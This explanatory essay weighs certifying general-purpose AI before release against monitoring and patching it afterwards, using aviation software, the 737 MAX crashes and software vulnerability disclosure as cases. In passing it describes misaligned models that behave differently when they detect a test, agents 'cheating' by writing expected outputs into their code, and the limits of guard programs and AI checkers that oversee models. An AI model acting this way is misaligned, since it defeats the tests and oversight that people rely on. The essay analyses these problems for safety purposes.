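# Should general-purpose AI be certified before release or monitored and fixed afterwards?

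## Two ways to decide that an AI system is safe enough

General-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is software that people can use for many purposes its developer did not choose. The same model can draft a letter, explain a blood test or write a computer program, and once a developer connects it to other software, it can also send the letter or run the program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote to inform governments, estimated that almost a billion people use such systems.

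These systems sometimes invent facts, write faulty code or give bad advice. Developers can make them fail less often, but according to the same report, the failures are still too common for many high-stakes settings. So somebody has to decide when a system is safe enough to use, and on what grounds.

Older branches of engineering have two ways of deciding whether a system is safe enough. Reliability certification is approval given before use, based on evidence that the design or the failure rate (failures per hour of operation or per use) meets a set standard. Incident response is the work of noticing, containing, investigating and correcting failures in a system that is already running. Most industries do some of both but differ in which they rely on more.

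### A smoke alarm and a video site

Household smoke alarms are tested and certified before they are installed. In the United States, testing companies check them against a standard called UL 217, and *Standards Update Notice* (2022) lists the requirements used by one such company, Intertek. Some newer alarms contain a gas sensor as well as a smoke sensor. For the gas sensor, the maker can submit calculations that predict no more than 2.5 failures per million hours of operation, or about a 2 percent chance of failure in any one year. The maker bases these calculations on reliability data for the components, using a method from a military handbook. The testers also expose finished alarms to burning foam, smouldering foam, cooking smoke and electrical surges.

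Regulators apply the same reasoning where much more is at stake. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim such as this needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence that fits both. These requirements are easy to meet for a smoke alarm. Failure means staying silent in smoke, the alarm operates in a home, and a laboratory can make smoke. Laboratory tests can therefore come close to the alarm's pattern of use, meaning the mix of inputs and situations that a system meets in real life. If the test differs from the pattern of use, the measured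 failure rate applies only to the test.

A YouTube outage in 2016 shows how incident response works. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes how a bug in the caching system, which keeps data in memory so that servers can fetch it quickly, took the site down worldwide for fifteen minutes. Google had no proof in advance that such a bug could not occur, but its engineers could see the outage and get the site running again. One of their attempts, a risky way of shedding load, did not work. The usual tools for incident response are patches, which correct known faults, and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier version.

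Incident response has standards too, but engineers apply them to a running service. *Know thy enemy*, Matt Brown's guide for Google's cloud customers, starts from an "error budget", the downtime per year that the owner of a service will accept. A service meant to work 99.99 percent of the time has a budget of about 53 minutes. Brown's team typically considers any single risk unacceptable if it is likely to use more than a quarter of the budget. Here that limit is about 13 minutes, so a risk likely to cause one fifteen-minute worldwide outage a year would slightly exceed it.

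Companies that release first usually combine repair with layered defences, which are several safeguards in sequence, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Layered defences are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several safeguards at once. Many companies also use staged release, gradually giving the system to more users or more demanding tasks as evidence builds up. AI developers have taken much of this approach from software security.

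### Why general-purpose AI strains both

General-purpose models have no fixed list of tasks, which makes their accuracy hard to measure. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, contrasts them with earlier, narrow AI systems, whose developers could calculate accuracy because they had fixed the task in advance. There is no settled standard of correctness for a general-purpose model's open-ended output. If an officer asks for a summary of a long witness statement, many different summaries would be acceptable, and a bad one may differ from a good one by a single omission. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) makes the same point about language models that do general office work, where correctness is hard to specify and check, yet failures can have serious consequences.

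People also change how they use a system over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A test that matched their habits in the first week would have matched them less well by the sixth month. Developers don't have a full list of what could go wrong either. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically work through the ways people might misuse their systems.

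The other source of strain is that a model acquires its behaviour by training on large amounts of data, not from rules that people write line by line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model develops its own strategies for solving problems during training. These strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word, and the company says it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

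This matters because certification has never relied on testing alone (the section on aircraft software explains why). Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can vouch for traditional software because they know exactly how it works and can reason from its design that it will behave as intended. Engineers can't make that argument for a language model, in which Bloomfield and Rushby expect a huge number of rare defects that further training only partly suppresses. The model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over.

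Learned behaviour also makes incident response harder. When YouTube went down, there was a piece of faulty code to find. An AI model has no single faulty line to remove, so a patch may be new training, a filter or a new instruction. Each patch also weakens the evidence gathered before it, so a developer that patches every week is in effect running an uncertified system. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested after any change to a model, its instructions or its tools, because results from the old configuration may no longer apply.

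Current practice does not make up for either weakness. According to Ziosi and colleagues, before release AI developers rely mostly on capability thresholds, levels of skill at which they add safeguards, in place of estimates of how likely and how severe a given harm would be. After release, monitoring is patchy and largely voluntary. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a system in which almost all checks happen before release and there are few ways to monitor what happens afterwards, whereas aviation and medicine have established channels for reporting accidents and side effects.

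### Four properties of a failure

How much to trust either method depends mostly on how often the failure in question happens, how bad it is, whether anyone notices it, and whether anyone can undo it.

Risk is traditionally judged by how often failures happen and how severe they are. Pan and colleagues give the usual rule that risk is roughly the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They also warn that averages are unreliable for AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with limited human supervision. Most agent failures are harmless, but a few are catastrophic, and these rare cases dominate the average. A developer could therefore collect thousands of harmless failures and still know very little about the average severity.

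Whether anyone notices a failure is a separate matter, as smoke alarms show. A dead alarm looks just like a working one and usually cannot signal that it has failed, so how long a home goes unprotected depends heavily on how often somebody tests the alarm. *Smoke Alarm Paradox*, a 2012 paper by Arthur Lee, an engineer at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimates that over ten years of service a home is unprotected for 33.5 weeks with yearly testing, 5 with monthly testing and 3 with weekly testing. (The totals look about three times too high for the failure rate given with them, but the ratios hold at any constant rate.) The alarm is equally reliable in each case, and more frequent testing shortens only the time to detection, which is the time between the first occurrence of a failure and its recognition by someone able to act.

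Under UL 217, a gas sensor need not meet the limit of 2.5 failures per million hours if the alarm monitors the sensor's predicted failure modes and gives a trouble signal when one occurs. The opposite extreme is an undetected error, which nobody reports or fixes because nobody recognises it as a failure.

Failures also differ in whether their harm can be undone. YouTube came back after fifteen minutes, and its viewers had lost little. The harm from an irreversible failure remains after engineers correct the system or switch it off, as when a system sends a private document to the wrong person or deletes an archive that has no backup. Agents make this problem more pressing because they leave people less time to step in before an action takes effect. Sometimes the faulty system itself cannot be withdrawn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that publishes a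 model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, cannot recall the copies. A rollback therefore does not reach them.

### Harm before a fix

A simple model connects most of these properties. It estimates how much harm a fault does between its first appearance and its repair:

harm before the fix = uses per day × probability of failure per use × harm per failure × (days to detect + days to fix)

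Site reliability engineers use a similar calculation. Brown calculates the expected yearly loss from a risk by adding the time to detect a failure and the time to repair it, then multiplying the sum by the number of failures per year and the share of users affected. He cautions that the result is no more precise than the guesses that go into it, and the same applies to estimates of AI risk.

Suppose that a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day, a round but roughly realistic number. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, gives 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone by mid-2025, and one conversation can contain several messages. Suppose also that one conversation in a million goes wrong in some particular way, and that the developer takes three days to notice the problem and one more to fix it. That makes 1,000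 failures a day, or 4,000 over the four days.

If the failure is a rude answer, this is bearable. Across four billion conversations, four thousand people have an unpleasant moment before the fault is fixed. Testers who tried a few thousand conversations before release would probably never have seen it. Detecting the fault sooner helps more than repairing it faster, because halving the detection time brings the total down to 2,500, while halving the repair time brings it down only to 3,500.

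Suppose instead that the failure is a small error in a tax calculation that costs each affected user $50. If the developer detects it after three days and fixes it on the fourth, users lose $200,000 in all. If nobody notices it, they lose over $18 million in the first year and as much again every year after that. There is no limit on how long detection can take, so there is no limit on the total loss. A team that can fix anything within an hour does not help if nobody tells it about the error. A developer cannot safely estimate detection time from its incident log, because the log contains only the failures that somebody noticed.

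The formula fails in a different way for catastrophes. At a billion conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a trillion conversations and kills 10,000 people should happen about once in 1,000 days. For a four-day response, the formula gives 0.004 failures, or 40 deaths, which could not actually happen because each failure kills 10,000. The formula counts only the failures that follow the first. Leaving out the first makes no difference when there are 1,000 failures a day, but here counting it raises the expected number to 1.004, and even an instant response would prevent only the 0.004. A quick repair also can't undo smaller irreversible harms, though it can prevent more of them.

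The following cases test the claim that release and repair works for chatbots, whose typical failures are minor, visible and brief, but does not work when a failure is irreversible, catastrophic or never noticed. If the claim is right, the risk of such failures calls for evidence of safety before release, however quickly the developer can issue a patch.

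## Aircraft software and the Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation's well-known reliability target is that a potentially catastrophic failure condition on a passenger aircraft should arise less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a critical system that just meets this target has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically on at least one of them. (This assumes about 100 million flight hours in all, or nine hours a day for each aircraft.) Since an aircraft has many such systems, they do not think the target unreasonable.

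They also note that the target excludes software faults, because nobody knows how to show that a complex program meets it. The target comes from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and covers faults such as worn parts and broken wiring.

### Three billion hours without a failure

The obvious way to show that a program meets the target is to run it and wait. Suppose that it fails at a constant average rate. The probability that it runs for a given time without failing is then e^(−rate × hours). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below some limit, engineers need a test so long that a program failing at exactly that limit would get through it only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for the hours gives:

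hours of testing with no failures = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the test must last about three times the average interval between the failures it is meant to rule out.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
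| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but 10,000 machines would still need 34 years to reach the aviation target. The modest target in the first row is within reach, since a hundred machines could meet it in under two weeks. (With uses in place of hours, the same formula gives the number of tests that a language model needs.)

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a test with no failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have the same confidence in a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion. A strong prior belief can make up for a shorter test, but the conclusion then rests mainly on that belief. In one of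 their examples, the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe that the program meets the target before the test begins.

Some engineers object to giving software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that programs do not corrode or wear out, and that a program's chance of failing can change abruptly. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that a program which fails on some input will always fail on it, but argues that probability is still the right way to describe when the next failure will happen, because nobody knows when that input will next arrive.

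Littlewood seems right about the principle, but the leap-year program shows that the formula can underestimate how much testing is needed. Test hours count only if the testing matches how the software is used, and four years of testing without a leap day did not match it. So if Daniels and Tudor are right, 3 billion hours is too few.

### Why repairs and duplicate programs do not shorten the test

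When a program fails, programmers normally fix the fault and run it again, and failures usually become rarer. Reliability-growth models extend that trend to estimate how reliable the program will be after further repairs. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) whether such a model could get a program to the aviation range with less testing.

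Butler and Finelli took data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One of them failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1 percent after its sixth. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, as flight-control software might, that allows about three failures per quadrillion inputs. If this program's failure rate kept falling on exactly the same trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and waiting for the 23rd to cause a failure would alone take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

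Testing finds frequent faults first. Each repair leaves rarer faults behind, which take longer to find and improve reliability less when fixed. Littlewood gives data from a command and control system in which the average time between failures rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. That improvement of less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much testing. He also cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. No laboratory would find such a fault, but if a million computers ran the program continuously, it would appear on one of them about every two days. This is an advantage of releasing software widely and collecting reports, provided that the first failure is tolerable.

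A repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood sees no upper limit on how much that could reduce reliability. For safety-critical software, he thinks the cautious course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free hours since the last change.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and let the versions vote. Suppose there are three versions, each fails once in a million runs, and the system fails when at least two fail together. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are independent, the system fails in about three runs per trillion. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

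Engineers cannot show by testing that versions of a program fail independently, because the shared failures they need to rule out are too rare to observe. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would estimate one system failure in about 3 billion hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

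Where shared failures are frequent enough to observe, experiments have found more of them than there would be if versions of a program failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program, ran each on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's version fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data, which found that voting among three versions was still five to nine times more reliable than using one. If the versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, voting would make them more than 300,000 times more reliable.

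### What regulators accept instead

Aviation regulators dealt with the problem by not asking for a failure rate. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, assigns each program a level based on how serious its failure would be, and requires more evidence at higher levels. This evidence concerns how people designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program. As Daniels and Tudor report, the standard also warns that reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

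Littlewood and Strigini describe several design features that make such evidence more convincing. Engineers can keep the design simple, change as little as possible from a version that has worked well, and separate the safety-critical functions from the rest. They can also build monitors that are as independent as possible of the system they monitor. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes the real world correctly.

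Even so, Littlewood and Strigini consider evidence of this kind far too weak to support a figure of one in a billion. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known, they put the chance that the next will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would therefore leave a one in twelve chance that the next program misses its target. Another response is to require less reliability from the software. Under the British nuclear guidelines of the time, a plant's designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other protection as well.

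The FAA and its European counterpart still disagree about how far to trust evidence of a good development process. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European agency does not accept such evidence as the only protection against a single mistake that disables all the flight controls, and it promotes separately written software for those controls.

So aviation certification relies on judgement about a design that engineers understand, and the quality of that judgement depends on their assumptions. Those assumptions were wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX.

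### What failed before the 737 MAX flew

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, as a variant of an aircraft first approved half a century earlier. New, larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled in some critical situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted a surface on the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air seemed too steep. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure this angle. If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

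*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest public account of what happened. Democrats on the committee produced it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements about motives can be disputed, but most of its dates and figures come from Boeing and FAA records.

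Several people at Boeing had nearly identified the problem. In June 2016, one employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing also redesigned MCAS that year to give it more control over the aircraft, but did not redo the analysis of single and multiple failures that it had already finished. The company assumed that repeated false activations would be no worse than one.

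Boeing also relied on pilots as the backup. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to this kind of fault within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator in late 2012, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing mentioned the episode in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. The FAA had agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

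More hours of ordinary testing would not have exposed the danger, because the software could have run for decades without causing trouble as long as the sensor worked. Boeing had found the danger in the simulator session before release, almost six years before the first crash, but the people responsible did not act on it.

One possible reason is that the FAA had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing employees. In a November 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents in that role said they had experienced undue pressure. Yet Boeing and a draft FAA review both concluded after the first crash that the work on MCAS had complied with the rules, which, if true, means that compliance was poor evidence of safety.

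### Five months between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times. The problem was detected quickly after the crash. By 6 November, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive. The House committee calls the overall response "woefully inadequate".

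The directive told crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved. It did not mention MCAS, because an FAA manager had removed the name from the draft. The agency later said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive should have explained MCAS and required training on it, because the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those in the procedure. On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a description of the system.

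In early December, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life of about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

Some rough arithmetic shows why that decision could have seemed defensible. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the estimated 15 crashes come to about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying, so the estimate implied only about a 2 percent chance of another crash before July. But it assumed that 99 pilots out of 100 would react correctly. If only 90 would, the expected number of crashes would be ten times higher, and the chance of one before July would be about 20 percent. The FAA had little basis for the higher figure. One crew was known to have died in this emergency, and the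 test pilot had failed to control it in the simulator, though the FAA had apparently not heard about the simulator test.

The pilots were also a weaker backup than they seemed, because a single faulty sensor could both cause the emergency and make it harder for them to handle (a common-cause failure). The false reading that set off MCAS also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had not allowed for these combined warnings when it assumed pilots would react in four seconds.

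On 27 November 2018, a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the fix might take about six weeks, but the MAX had still not returned to service when the committee reported 22 months later. Between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387 and exposing more passengers to the same fault.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March, authorities in China, Britain, France, Australia and several other countries had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. That evening the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It did so the next day, after Boeing showed it that flight 302 had followed a similar path to Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, and that wreckage from flight 302 suggested the flight-control software MCAS was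 involved.

Incident response could have saved the passengers on the second flight, but not those on the first, whose crash revealed the fault. The FAA knew roughly what was wrong within days and could have stopped the flights without waiting for new software. Instead, it relied on a temporary safeguard while Boeing worked on a patch. When a failure kills people, stopping use of the system is usually the only response that is fast enough, because a repair takes longer and itself needs careful checking. Stopping is expensive, though, and the FAA wanted firm evidence first. A rule agreed in advance would have removed the FAA's discretion, for example by requiring a new aircraft to be grounded after any unexplained fatal crash until its makers had ruled out a design fault.

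### Checking an AI model from outside

Engineers could eventually explain MCAS in full, including the sensor and the rule that it triggered. Nobody can yet do that for a large AI model, so the usual evidence about design is missing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the methods of safety-critical engineering to AI, from self-driving vehicles to general-purpose language models. In their position paper of October 2025, they argue that making an opaque model trustworthy from the inside is an "intractable" problem. They consider better training necessary, but not enough to justify relying on a model.

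Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the model as an untrusted component and put checks around it. A separate program, called a guard, examines what the model proposes and blocks anything unsafe. Where possible, the guard is conventional software that engineers can assure in the usual way. The rest of the system should fail safely and have enough layers that no single failure causes an accident. How reliable the system must be depends on what it is for, so they want regulators to look at each deployed system and its setting, not only the model.

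This works well where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Planning delivery routes for a thousand parcels may take a model great skill, but a short program can confirm that every parcel has a place and no van is overloaded. Guards can also control actions without judging the reasoning behind them. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above $500 unless a person approves it. For agents, this may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it limits the damage even when nobody can tell whether the model is right.

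The 737 MAX crashes suggest that a safeguard needs its own reliable source of information, and that its designers need to know what it will do when that source is wrong. MCAS was a safeguard meant to step in when the aircraft seemed to be in a dangerous position, and it caused the crashes because it acted on a false reading. The false reading also overloaded the pilots, who were another safeguard.

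The proposal is weakest for open-ended work such as summarising a witness statement. A checker would have to interpret the statement about as well as the model does to detect an important omission, so in practice it would be another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but say that AI checkers must be fundamentally different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Models trained on similar text may well share blind spots, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. If a model makes a serious omission in one summary out of 1,000, and the checker independently misses one such omission in 1,000, one summary in a million gets through with a serious omission. If the checker shares the model's blind spots and misses every such omission, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Measuring the checker's reliability is also hard, because somebody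 must already know which summaries are bad.

Current practice does not solve this. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, found that safety-critical fields such as carmaking have formal frameworks for checking AI, while methods in business services are still being developed. One practitioner relies on reference datasets with known answers, and another, in financial analytics, has several models check one another. A third wants tests for "cheating", in which an AI agent writes the expected output into its program without solving the problem. Reference datasets help with routine tasks but cover only cases that somebody has already solved. Agreement between models is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

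Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems built around a language model cannot be dependable without external checking. Where no adequate check exists, their method therefore cannot justify relying on the model, and they offer no alternative. A police force could still use the model's summaries to decide which statements to read first, as long as an officer eventually reads every statement. But before the force drops a case because of a summary, an officer has to read the full statement, which takes up most of the time saved.

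## Software security: reporting, patches and layered defences

Makers of ordinary software rarely have to prove that it is secure before releasing it. They test it, put it on sale and expect outsiders to keep finding security flaws, which let someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another customer's data. Over several decades the industry has settled on a routine for handling these flaws, and AI developers have copied much of it.

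### From discovery to installation

One flaw handled this way was in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters. It let a visitor who had not logged in insert a database command into a request and read anything in the site's database. Anthropic (2026) lists it on a public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read.

A reported flaw may not be real, so Anthropic sends many of its models' findings to outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. The finder then reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, because a public announcement would also alert attackers. The report comes with a deadline so that maintainers can't put off a fix indefinitely. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives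 the company's limit as 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

The flaw also gets a public identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that a hospital and its software supplier can be sure they mean the same flaw. The one in Ghost is CVE-2026-26980. Many flaws also get a severity score out of 10, and the Ghost flaw scored 9.1.

The maintainers then write and release a patch. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and Google's researchers think they may now be using AI to automate that comparison (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Anthropic therefore waits before publishing full technical details of a patched flaw. The wait has been 45 days and falls to 30 in January 2027.

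A patch protects only the people who install it. The median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to use is 87 days, according to a Moody's study covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). But the security firm Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two studies cover different samples, but together they suggest that a typical organisation stays open to attack for well over two months after attacks begin. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that 23 percent of exploited flaws were already under attack by the day their identifier came out, so even prompt patching can come too late.

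For ordinary software, the estimate of harm before a fix must also include the days until users install the patch, which may be the longest delay of all. Chatbots have an advantage because the developer runs the model on its own servers, so one change reaches every user at once. Developers who publish a model's weights give up that advantage.

### Why security has no failure rate

An attacker deliberately changes the pattern of use and needs only one request that works, so a failure rate measured under ordinary use is misleading. Ordinary readers do not put database commands in their requests, so a Ghost site could have served a billion pages without the flaw showing. The formula for failure-free testing would have given that site a very low failure rate.

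Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one 64-bit number out of about 18 billion billion possibilities. Testers trying a billion random numbers a second would need nearly 600 years, on average, to hit it. An attacker who has read the code can send it on the first attempt. A program's average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how long it will withstand an attacker.

Some governments certify security products under a scheme called Common Criteria. Like DO-178C in aviation, the scheme does not assign the product a failure rate.

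Security teams instead ask how much damage a flaw could do and whether anyone is exploiting it. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in that period (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*). At Microsoft, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Attackers pick the flaws that are worth most to them, so the 1.4 percent is not a failure rate that applies equally to every flaw. If defenders closed all the flaws attackers value most, some attackers would presumably move on to others.

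### Does patching make software safer?

The security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that finding and announcing software flaws is worthwhile in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). A flaw does no harm until an attacker learns of it. Announcing it helps people who patch promptly, but also tells attackers how to attack everyone else. Suppose an announcement leads to $2 million of damage among people who patch late, while attackers who discovered the flaw by themselves would do $10 million of damage before anyone noticed. The announcement reduces expected damage only if attackers had more than a one in five chance of finding the flaw by themselves.

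Rescorla also reasoned that if repairs were depleting a program's flaws, people should find fewer as the program aged. He looked at public records for several operating systems and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter used better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of flaws in the original code were becoming rarer. But the improvement was slow, with the median flaw in that code surviving for at least 2.6 years. Newer code accounted for 38 percent of the reported flaws.

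This evidence suggests that patching makes a given piece of code safer over a period of years. Developers who replace an AI model within a year have much less time to accumulate repairs, although they can use what they learned from one model to train the next.

AI has also weakened Rescorla's argument, which depends on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaw. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, so in January 2027 it will cut its 90-day limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted two duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in early September and 1,670 in early November. Some of that increase may come from Anthropic updating the ledger in large batches, but it fits the company's explanation.

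Patches can also cause damage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for a program that watches computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update made the program look for 21 values when it had received only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they had never really used the 21st value. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines then cancelled thousands of flights.

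CrowdStrike rolled the update back quickly, but the rollback could not fix computers that crashed every time they started, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company had sent the update to all its customers at once. With a staged release, it would probably have stopped the update after a small fraction of the damage.

Accidents like this give organisations a reason to hesitate before applying patches. Zero Day Initiative remarked in *The October 2025 Security Update Review* (2025) that the last thing anyone needs is more people who are afraid to apply patches. An organisation that waits a week to see whether a patch is safe may be attacked during that week.

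### More flaws than people can fix

In 2026, AI made software flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of catalogued flaws (CVEs) for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

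The number of exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number published. VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published flaws fell from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 percent a year later. If half of 2025's flaws were published in the first half of that year, attackers exploited about 460 of them, slightly fewer than the 495 in the first half of 2026. Google's narrower count rose more steeply, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Defenders now have to search through more than twice as many flaws to find the ones that matter.

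Microsoft's customers have felt this most. The company fixed 195 flaws in October 2025, a monthly record by the Zero Day Initiative's count. A year later, it fixed more than 1,400 in one month, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026). *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) puts the November figure at 1,093. Corporate security teams often test each update before installing it, to make sure it does not break other software. By mid-October, Microsoft had fixed over 4,000 flaws that year, but the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those known to be exploited. A firm that could pick out those 26 in advance could safely leave most of the others for later, but nobody can be sure which flaws attackers will exploit until the attacks begin.

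Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have fewer people to share the work. Anthropic's Glasswing programme uses the company's strongest models to find flaws. At the start of November, Anthropic's ledger listed 217 flaws as "fixed", and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's dashboard for the same date showed 629 patched out of 5,087 reported. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two and explains that the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, so it is probably the better measure of repair.

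Even on the larger figure, maintainers are falling behind. By 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to dashboard totals preserved in a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). The share patched has since risen from 6 to 12 percent, but the number unpatched has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

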